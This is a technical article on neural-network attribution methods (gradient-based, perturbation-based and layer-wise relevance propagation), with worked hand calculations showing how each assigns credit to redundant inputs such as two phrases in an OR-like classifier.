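# How gradient, perturbation and relevance-propagation attribution methods treat redundant inputs

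## Attribution methods, baselines and redundant inputs

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a trained model. Researchers use these scores to debug image classifiers, to find which words led to a text classification, and to check whether a medical model relies on clinical information or on accidental patterns in its training data.

Attribution scores are hard to interpret when inputs are redundant. Suppose a film review contains the phrases "great" and "loved it", and a classifier outputs "positive" whenever at least one of them is present. The output stays "positive" if either phrase is deleted alone and changes only if both are deleted.

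Published methods disagree about how much credit to give "great", and each of the possible answers describes something true about the classifier. A method could split the credit equally between the two phrases, since they play the same part. It could give each phrase full credit, because each would have produced the output alone, though the credits then add up to twice the effect. It could name one phrase and ignore the other, which keeps the explanation short. It could also credit neither, since the output did not depend on either one alone.

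The model's output $f(x)$ is a number, such as the probability of "positive", and its input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. Blaming a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, but an input can't simply be left out of a network, because every pixel always has some value. The analyst therefore picks a baseline to represent absence, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent a word.

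The choice of baseline depends on the problem, and different baselines can give different scores for the same model and input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies, so a baseline can be a distribution of inputs.

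Many methods aim for completeness, which requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Each phrase in the review is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent. The output is 1 with both phrases and 0 with neither, so the scores must sum to 1. This rules out $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ but allows $(½, ½)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in general, completeness gives one equation with as many unknowns as inputs, so there are infinitely many solutions without further requirements.

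### Necessary inputs and sufficient inputs

An input is necessary if replacing it alone with its baseline changes the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same when every other input is replaced with its baseline. "Great" is sufficient but not necessary. If a classifier outputs "negative" only when "not" and "good" occur together, each word is necessary but neither is sufficient. Inputs are redundant if each is sufficient on its own.

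The same idea applies to groups. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) defines a minimal core as the smallest subset that preserves the result. The paper is about the steps of a language model's written reasoning, but the definition also works for inputs. The review has two minimal cores, one for each phrase. The paper also distinguishes preserving the final answer from preserving the model's probabilities, so whether inputs count as redundant depends on which output one measures and how closely. If deleting "great" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.90, the phrase is redundant for the label but not for the probability.

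A list that ranks features by necessity can leave out redundant ones. *An Interventional Approach to Real-Time Disaster Assessment via Causal Attribution* (2025) describes a tool that shows users the 20 features most necessary to the model's prediction for a county they click on. The features come from sources that include Reddit, news and satellite data. If a news feature and a satellite feature were each enough for the prediction, neither would be necessary, and both could be missing from the list.

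*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured how far necessity and sufficiency diverge in explanations by language models. Each response cited three features, which the researchers ranked once by each criterion. The mean correlation between the two rankings ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 in an advisor-recommendation task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in a prompt-monitoring task. These averages probably miss the clearest cases of redundancy. If all three features were fully redundant, their necessity scores would all be zero, and the response would have been left out because a rank correlation is undefined when all the scores on one criterion are equal.

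Some methods report both necessity and sufficiency. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) uses a separate conditional probability for each. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also keeps the two together. It averages over many sets of suspected causes, whereas a rival method reports only the highest-scoring set.

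### Redundancy, correlation and saturation

The two phrases in the review are redundant because the classifier computes their logical OR. Anyone can verify this by running the model on four inputs (both phrases, each alone, and neither), without looking at a dataset.

Inputs can be correlated in the data without being redundant in the function a model computes. Suppose a dataset lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model uses only the Celsius column. The columns are perfectly correlated, but only changing the Celsius value changes the output. Inputs can also be redundant without being correlated, since the classifier would still compute an OR of "great" and "loved it" if the two phrases occurred independently in reviews.

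The two get mixed up partly because some methods' definition of a missing feature depends on the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes an interventional version from a conditional one. The interventional version fills in a missing feature from the baseline whatever the other features are, while the conditional version averages over values that are likely given the features still present. These versions agree only when the features are independent. Under the conditional version, removing the Celsius reading while Fahrenheit remains removes no information, because Celsius can be calculated from Fahrenheit. The Fahrenheit reading then behaves like a redundant input even though the model never uses it.

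*MCIR* (2026) takes this approach deliberately. Its score depends on how much information a feature carries about the output beyond a chosen set of neighbouring features, so an exact copy of a neighbour scores zero. If each temperature column is in the other's neighbourhood, both therefore score zero. The paper notes that the score cannot distinguish an original from its duplicate without additional structural information.

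An output is saturated when more evidence no longer changes it, which can happen with only one input. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, yet resetting $x$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. The input is therefore necessary, and it cannot be redundant because the function has no other inputs.

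Redundancy can also occur without saturation. With $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs at 1, resetting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but raising either one above 1 increases the output. The small network that Shrikumar and colleagues drew, which computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, has both redundancy and saturation. With both inputs at 1, resetting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged and the gradient is also zero, so it is easy to mistake one problem for the other.

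### Gradient methods

The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to one input. It plays the part that a coefficient plays in a linear model. Gradient × input multiplies that slope by the input's value:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, this formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the baseline explicit and averages the slope along the straight path from baseline to input:

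$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, one computes the gradients at a series of points on the path, averages them, and multiplies by the distance moved. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along the whole path gives the total change in output.

A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many inputs there are. Integrated gradients repeats both passes 20 to 300 times, according to "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the method.

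### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output. Write $x_S$ for the input with the features in the set $S$ kept and all others at baseline, and $N$ for the set of all features. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, is the simplest:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{N \setminus \{i\}})$$

For images, analysts often occlude a patch of pixels at a time, and the size of the patch affects the result.

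The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It averages the effect of adding feature $i$ over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Leave-one-out uses only the term in which $i$ comes last.

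Another approach is to remove random subsets of features many times and fit a linear model to the resulting outputs. Each feature is coded as 1 when kept and 0 when removed, and its fitted coefficient is its score. LIME, an early example, gives more weight to masked inputs that are closer to the original. KernelSHAP weights them so that a fit over all possible masks gives the exact Shapley values, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

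Mask searches return a region instead of a full list of graded scores. One version looks for the smallest set that preserves the output:

$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_S) \approx f(x)$$

Another version searches for the smallest set of inputs whose removal destroys the output. In the review, this search has to include both phrases, while the search for a set that preserves the output can stop at one.

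All these methods need only the model's outputs, so they work even on a model behind an online service, but they require many forward passes. Leave-one-out takes one pass per feature plus one for the original input. Exact Shapley values take $2^n$ passes for $n$ features. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practitioners estimate the values by sampling.

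### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the network, splitting it at each unit among the units that fed it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes LRP as a family of rules under the single constraint that total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

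Let $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ be what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ (its activation times the connecting weight), and let $z_j$ be the sum of these contributions plus the bias, a constant that the unit adds. If unit $j$ holds relevance $R_j$, the epsilon rule sends unit $i$ the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of its shares from all the units above it. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps these shares from becoming very large when $z_j$ is near zero. The bias and $\varepsilon$ both absorb some relevance, so total relevance is only approximately conserved from layer to layer.

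A different rule keeps only positive contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} \, R_j$$

The plus sign means that negative terms count as zero. Suppose a unit without bias has relevance 1 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. The epsilon rule, with $\varepsilon$ near zero, assigns them relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, while the positive-only rule assigns 1 and 0. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) also describes a gamma rule, which favours positive contributions by an adjustable amount without discarding the negative ones.

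DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences from the baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records every unit's activation. At a nonlinearity $y = g(z)$, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio

$$m = \frac{g(z) - g(z')}{z - z'}$$

where $z'$ is the value of $z$ on the baseline. One multiplies these ratios and the connecting weights along each route from an input to the output, sums over routes, and multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$.

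The one-input function above illustrates the rule for $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0. Between the baseline and the input, the value entering the hidden unit $\max(0, 1 - x)$ falls from 1 to −1 and the value leaving it falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is $(0 - 1)/(-1 - 1) = ½$. The weights on either side are both −1, so the multiplier for $x$ is also ½. Multiplying it by the input's difference from the baseline, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output, even though the slope at $x = 2$ is zero. A later variant, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative differences separately.

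These methods need a single backward pass, and DeepLIFT also needs a forward pass on the baseline. On the image network VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 204.1 explanations a second with LRP, 5.8 with integrated gradients and 2.4 with occlusion. The gap depends on the settings, and they used 25 evaluations for integrated gradients and patches of 32 by 32 pixels for occlusion. Occluding each of the 50,176 pixels separately would have been far slower.

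### Where the families overlap

The boundaries between families are partly a matter of presentation. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both modified gradients. Epsilon-LRP follows the ordinary chain rule but replaces the slope $g'(z)$ at each nonlinearity with $g(z)/z$, then multiplies the result by the input. DeepLIFT replaces the slope with its own ratio and multiplies the result by the input's difference from the baseline.

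For a ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0, z)$, the ratio $g(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, epsilon-LRP is therefore the same as gradient × input, apart from the small stabilising constant.

Samek and colleagues show that for a linear model without a bias, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, leave-one-out, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule all give $w_i x_i$ when the baseline is zero. The methods can give different attributions for an OR, which is not linear because the effect of one phrase depends on whether the other is present.

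Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Any method defined only in terms of $f$ and its gradients has this property, but relevance propagation works through the internal units, so its scores can depend on how the network implements the function.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model does, which may differ from what a person finds convincing. There are no true scores to compare against, so researchers test it indirectly. A common procedure, pixel-flipping, removes inputs from the highest-scored to the lowest and records how quickly the output falls. Other tests keep only the top-ranked inputs, or retrain the model without them. Sarpong and Commey report that these tests are not equivalent and that a method which ranks highest on one metric often ranks lowest on another.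 Redundancy can cause such a conflict. If an attribution ranks the redundant phrase "great" first, the output stays the same whether that phrase is removed or is the only one kept, so the ranking looks worthless on the first test and perfect on the second. Even a large fall in the output is ambiguous, because an image with missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method, so they judged methods by axioms instead.

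## Two sufficient inputs worked out by hand under each method

On a function that fits on one line, anyone can work out every attribution score with pencil and paper and compare it with what the function does. Shrikumar and colleagues motivated DeepLIFT in 2017 with a small network that computes a capped sum:

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

If each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the capped sum is the OR from the film review. It equals 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. We score the two inputs at $(1,1)$. Every calculation below uses a baseline of zero, and other baselines can change the scores.

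The 2017 network needs only one ReLU:

$$h = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 1 - h$$

At the baseline, the hidden unit $h$ is 1 and the output is 0. At $(1,1)$, the value entering the hidden unit is −1, so the unit is off and the output is 1.

### Gradients, removals and averages

At $(1,1)$ the sum is well past the cap, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient × input. Leave-one-out also gives two zeros, but for a different reason, which is that $x_2$ alone holds the output at 1:

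$$a_1 = y(1,1) - y(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Gradient × input also changes abruptly at the cap. At $(0.49, 0.49)$ the slope is still 1 and each input scores 0.49. At $(0.51, 0.51)$ both score 0, although the output has risen from 0.98 to 1.

For integrated gradients, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight path is $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $2\alpha$. The slope with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 from then on:

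$$a_1 = (1 - 0)\left( \int_0^{0.5} 1 \, d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0 \, d\alpha \right) = 0.5$$

The Shapley value averages an input's effect on the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding it second changes nothing because the output is already 1. The average is 0.5, and $x_2$ has the same value.

Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the hidden unit changes as it does in the one-input function at $x = 2$, so the multiplier is again 0.5. Each input moves by 1 from the baseline, so it gets a score of $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The RevealCancel variant gives the same result because both inputs push the hidden unit in the same direction, leaving no opposing effects to separate.

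Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all assign 0.5 to each input, but for different reasons. For integrated gradients, the slope is 1 for half of the path. For Shapley values, each input comes first in half of the orders. For DeepLIFT, the hidden unit's output falls half as far as the unit's input. The methods no longer agree when the inputs are unequal, as shown further down.

The scores also depend on which number we take as the output. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) considered $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5. With both inputs at 100, each gets 0.25, because one input already brings the output close to 1 and the two split the same increase of about 0.5. They recommended attributing the sum $x_1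 + x_2$ instead, which gives each input a score of 100 whether or not the other is present.

That removes the dilution, but only by switching to a quantity for which the inputs are not redundant. Leave-one-out changes in the same way, giving practically 0 for the sigmoid's output and 100 for the sum. Explaining why the model was confident may require a different output from explaining how much evidence it had.

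### Relevance propagation in two versions of the network

LRP starts with the output score of 1 and distributes it backward through the network. In the one-ReLU network, the output is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of $-h = 0$ from the hidden unit. The epsilon rule therefore assigns all the relevance to the bias and 0 to each input. Giving positive contributions more weight doesn't change this, because the hidden unit's contribution is still zero.

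Two ReLUs can compute the same capped sum:

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The left term is the sum, and the right term is the excess over the cap. At $(1,1)$ the sum unit outputs 2 and the excess unit outputs 1.

Under the epsilon rule, the output unit receives contributions of 2 and −1, which total 1, so the sum unit gets relevance 2 and the excess unit gets −1. The sum unit passes 1 to each input. The excess unit receives contributions of 1 from each input and −1 from its bias, which also total 1, so it passes −1 to each input and +1 to the bias. Each input ends with $1 - 1 = 0$, and the bias again holds all the relevance.

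The positive-only rule drops the excess unit's negative contribution, so all the relevance goes to the sum unit, which splits it equally between the inputs, giving them 0.5 each.

The gamma rule lies between the two. In the form that Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give, it adds a multiple $\gamma$ of each positive weight to that weight before splitting:

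$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i \,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_{k} x_{k} \,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^{+})} \, R_j$$

As *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) notes, this simple form assumes positive inputs and activations, which is the case here. With the bias counted in the denominator, as in the epsilon rule above, the contributions to the output become $2(1+\gamma)$ and −1, which total $1 + 2\gamma$. The two units therefore receive

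$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{2(1+\gamma)}{1+2\gamma}, \qquad R_{\text{excess}} = \frac{-1}{1+2\gamma}$$

Each input takes half of the sum unit's relevance. From the excess unit it takes a fraction $(1+\gamma)/(1+2\gamma)$, because the two inputs now contribute $1+\gamma$ each and the bias still contributes −1. Its score is

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1+2\gamma} - \frac{1+\gamma}{(1+2\gamma)^2} = \frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma)}{(1+2\gamma)^2}$$

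Each input's score is 0 at $\gamma = 0$, where the gamma rule is the same as the epsilon rule. The score approaches 0.5 as $\gamma$ grows and the rule approaches the positive-only rule. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives 0.25 as the commonly used value and also tests 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. On the two-ReLU network, each input scores about 0.002, 0.02 and 0.15 at those smaller values, and 0.28 at $\gamma = 0.25$, where the bias still receives 0.44 of the relevance.

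Practitioners often mix rules across layers. The same paper describes a composite that uses the epsilon rule on fully connected layers and the gamma rule on most convolutional ones. Applying that pattern here, with epsilon at the output and $\gamma = 0.25$ below it, gives each input $\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$, or about 0.17.

Relevance propagation can even give both inputs full credit. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe a rule that multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative shares by $-\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which they recommend when heatmaps are too diffuse, the sum unit gets 2 and the excess unit gets −1. The sum unit then passes $2 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ to each input and the excess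 unit passes −1 to each, so each input ends with 1. The inputs' total is twice the output because the sum unit has no negative contributions to offset its doubled positive ones, so conservation fails.

### Where the bias goes

The epsilon rule gives both inputs zero only if its denominator includes the bias. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that LRP reduces to gradient × input in networks with piecewise linear activations, but only under this condition. Without the bias, the excess unit in the two-ReLU network would split its relevance of −1 equally between the two inputs, and each input would get a total of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

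Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used another convention when they applied LRP to text classification in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, spreading each unit's bias equally over its inputs. In the one-ReLU network, the output's bias of 1 then counts as a contribution from the hidden unit, which gets relevance 1 even though it is off. The hidden unit's own bias of 1 adds 0.5 to each input's contribution of −1, making both contributions −0.5, so the inputs again score 0.5 each.

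Splitting the bias equally among the inputs can give negative credit to an input that never affects the output. Suppose the hidden unit has a third input with a weight of zero. Each input now gets a third of the bias, so the contributions are −0.67, −0.67 and 0.33. Dividing by their total of −1 gives scores of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33.

These are the scores for the capped sum at $(1,1)$ in both networks. The LRP rows include the bias in the denominator unless otherwise noted.

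| Method | One-ReLU network | Two-ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP, epsilon | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, gamma of 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| LRP, positive-only | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
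| LRP, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LRP, epsilon with the bias spread over inputs | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

### The same function with different scores

The gamma, positive-only and $\alpha\beta$ rows differ between columns, so these rules fail implementation invariance. Although the two formulas agree only when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, subtracting another unit, $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$, from the two-ReLU version makes them agree everywhere. That unit is off at $(1,1)$, so it doesn't change any of the scores.

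The difference comes from how each network represents the evidence. In the one-ReLU network, the presence of an input switches off a hidden unit, which leaves LRP no activation to divide among the inputs. In the two-ReLU network, the same evidence activates a hidden unit. The epsilon rule gives the same scores in both networks, zero for each input, because it is equivalent to gradient × input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

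DeepLIFT passes this test because it compares each unit with its activation on the baseline, where the hidden unit was on. It fails on a pair of networks that Sundararajan and colleagues constructed:

$$f = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input, and both output 1 at $(3,1)$. In $f$, the output of the ReLU applied to $x_1$ rises as much as its input, a ratio of 1. The final ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.5, so DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the input to the ReLU for $x_1$ rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of two thirds. The final ReLU has a ratio of 1, so DeepLIFT gives $(2, -1)$. Integrated gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both functions.

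They explain that this happens because the chain rule holds for slopes but not in general for ratios of finite differences. They add that this matters in practice because training can settle on different parameters for the same function, depending for instance on the random starting point, and the explanation should not change with those parameters.

Canonization, which rewrites a network in a standard form without changing its function, is a partial remedy. It is often applied to batch normalization layers, which at test time only rescale and shift activations by fixed amounts. Pahde and colleagues merged these layers into their neighbours in several image networks and one visual question-answering model. Explanations generally improved, though the effect depended on which aspect of quality they measured. Neither capped-sum network contains batch normalization, so merging such layers gives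 no reason to prefer one network over the other.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites the network more thoroughly, splitting each layer into a positive and a negative stream and propagating relevance from the positive stream's output. The two-ReLU network already has roughly this form. If the sum unit is the positive stream, its output of 2 splits into 1 and 1. A standard form makes scores comparable across networks, but the choice of form can still determine how credit is divided among redundant inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar failure for the multiplications inside attention layers, so the problem is not limited to ReLUs.

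### Complete methods that favour one input

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all satisfy completeness here and split the credit equally. The split is equal at $(1,1)$ because the methods treat the two identical inputs the same way, which completeness alone does not require. Integrating the slope along a path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ would also give scores that sum to 1, but $x_1$ would get all the credit.

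The function $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 0.9)$ has inputs that differ slightly. They are nearly redundant, since $x_2$ alone would give 90% of the output.

Along the straight path $(\alpha, 0.9\alpha)$, $x_1$ is always the larger input, so the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ throughout. Integrated gradients give $(1, 0)$. Leave-one-out gives $x_1$ a score of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and $x_2$ a score of 0. For the Shapley value, $x_1$ adds 1 if it arrives first and 0.1 if it arrives second, while $x_2$ adds 0.9 or nothing:

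$$a_1 = \frac{1 + 0.1}{2} = 0.55, \qquad a_2 = \frac{0.9 + 0}{2} = 0.45$$

Someone who read only the integrated gradients would conclude that $x_2$ played no part. If $x_2$ were slightly larger than $x_1$, they would conclude the same about $x_1$. Between $(1, 0.99)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, the integrated gradients jump from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$, while the Shapley values move only from $(0.505, 0.495)$ to $(0.5, 0.51)$. Montavon and colleagues consider such jumps a defect and ask that nearly equivalent inputs receive nearly equivalent explanations.

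Maxima matter in practice because max-pooling layers keep only the largest activation in a group. The original LRP rule for these layers, winner-take-all, gives all the relevance to the largest activation, which here produces $(1, 0)$. Montavon and colleagues recommend splitting the relevance in proportion to the activations instead, which gives $1/1.9$ and $0.9/1.9$, or about $(0.53, 0.47)$.

In the text classifier of Arras and colleagues, winner-take-all could hide a redundant phrase. Each filter scans the document for a pattern and passes on only its highest activation. If "great" and "loved it" both activated the same filter, all the relevance arriving through that filter would go to whichever phrase activated it more. The other phrase could receive credit only through other filters.

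Proportional splitting has the opposite weakness, because it can give most of the relevance to weak units. In a max pool with one activation of 1 and 99 activations of 0.1, it gives the strong unit $1/10.9$, about 0.09, and the weak units the remaining 0.91 between them. The Shapley value gives the strong unit about 0.90, because that unit adds at least 0.9 to the output whatever order the units are added in. The two methods nearly agree at $(1, 0.9)$ but can differ widely when a pool has many weak activations.

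DeepLIFT has no settled rule for maxima. The 2016 version used winner-take-all, but when two inputs tie exactly, its formula as written gives full credit to each, so the scores add up to twice the change in the output. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to treat maxima, other than by simply using gradients, as an open question.

Wiring matters here too. Montavon and colleagues build the maximum of two non-negative inputs from three ReLUs, one for the sum and one for each difference:

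$$s = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad d_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad d_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

A final ReLU then outputs half of their total, $y = \max\big(0,\; (s + d_1 + d_2)/2\big)$.

At $(1, 0.9)$ the difference $x_1 - x_2$ contributes 0.05 to the output and the sum $x_1 + x_2$ contributes 0.95. The positive-only rule gives all of the 0.05 to $x_1$ and splits the 0.95 in the ratio 1 to 0.9, into 0.5 and 0.45. The resulting scores, $(0.55, 0.45)$, equal the Shapley values, and this holds for any two non-negative inputs. The epsilon rule on the same network gives $(1, 0)$. Replacing a max-pooling unit with this equivalent circuit could therefore change the scores without changing any prediction.

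The methods also give different results on the capped sum when the inputs are unequal. At $(3, 1)$ each input is still sufficient alone, so leave-one-out gives 0 to both and the Shapley value gives 0.5 to both. On the straight path $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ the sum reaches the cap at $\alpha = 0.25$, so integrated gradients give $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$ and $1 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. DeepLIFT gives the same values as integrated gradients, because the value entering the hidden unit falls by 4 while the value leaving it falls by 1, which makes the multiplier $1/4$.

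The larger input gets more attribution because it covers more of the distance to the cap along that path. At $(99, 1)$ integrated gradients would give $(0.99, 0.01)$, although $x_2$ alone still produces the full output. The Shapley calculation uses only the outputs with each input fully present or fully absent, so the size of an input beyond the cap makes no difference.

| Method | Maximum at $(1, 0.9)$ | Capped sum at $(3, 1)$ |
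|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP, positive-only, on the ReLU versions above | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| LRP, winner-take-all pooling | 1, 0 | not applicable |
| LRP, proportional pooling | 0.53, 0.47 | not applicable |

The methods also disagree when both inputs are necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, because it limits the output along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because removing either one brings the output to 0. This counts the effect twice, whereas leave-one-out doesn't count it at all when the inputs are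 redundant.

### More than two redundant inputs

When real inputs contain redundant features, they usually contain more than two. A long review might contain ten phrases, each enough on its own to classify it as "positive". With $n$ redundant inputs, all equal to 1, the OR outputs 1 unless all $n$ are removed.

Leave-one-out gives every input a score of 0. In the Shapley calculation, only the first input added changes the output, and each input comes first in $1/n$ of the orderings, so each scores $1/n$. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also give each input $1/n$ on the one-ReLU network with $n$ inputs. For integrated gradients, this is because the sum of the inputs reaches the cap after $1/n$ of the path, and the gradient is zero after that. For DeepLIFT, it is because the value entering the hidden unit falls by $n$ while the value leaving it falls by 1.

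A linear fit to random removals behaves differently. Suppose an analyst removes each input with probability one half, independently of the others, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Each coefficient then equals the average output with that input kept minus the average output with it removed. With the input kept, the output is always 1. With it removed, the output is 1 unless the other $n - 1$ inputs are missing too, which has probability $1/2^{n-1}$:

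$$a_i = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$$

For two inputs this is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. For ten inputs it is about 0.002, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1, and the ten coefficients together account for 2 percent of the change in the output. With KernelSHAP's weights on the same masks, each coefficient is 0.1.

Sampling makes the problem worse, because with 20 redundant inputs only about one mask in a million removes them all. An analyst who drew 1,000 masks would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the output change. In nearly every run, the fit would return zeros, as if the inputs didn't matter. LIME gives more weight to masks near the original input, which further reduces the influence of the one mask that removes every redundant input. Fits to small numerical changes have a similar problem because, as Sundararajan and colleagues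 point out, the changes may never leave the flat part of the function.

A search for the smallest region that preserves the output returns one of $n$ equally good inputs, depending on where the search starts or how it breaks ties. A search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the output must return all $n$. Ten redundant phrases can therefore score 0, 0.002 or 0.1 each, or the explanation can include one phrase and omit the other nine, even when every calculation is correct.

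Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the OR is a simple example. Each input scores $1/n$ if we assume that every order of adding the inputs is equally likely, $1/2^{n-1}$ if we assume that every combination of removals is equally likely, and 0 if we assume that all the other inputs stay in place.

### From toy functions to trained networks

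The calculations show what each method does with a known function, but not how often trained networks compute something like an OR or whether a given input pushes them past the cap.

Some evidence suggests that saturation can be rare. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and used several attribution methods to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so they inferred that failures due to saturation are not common on that data. This evidence is indirect, because two methods can do equally well on such a task while giving different scores, and it comes from one small network.

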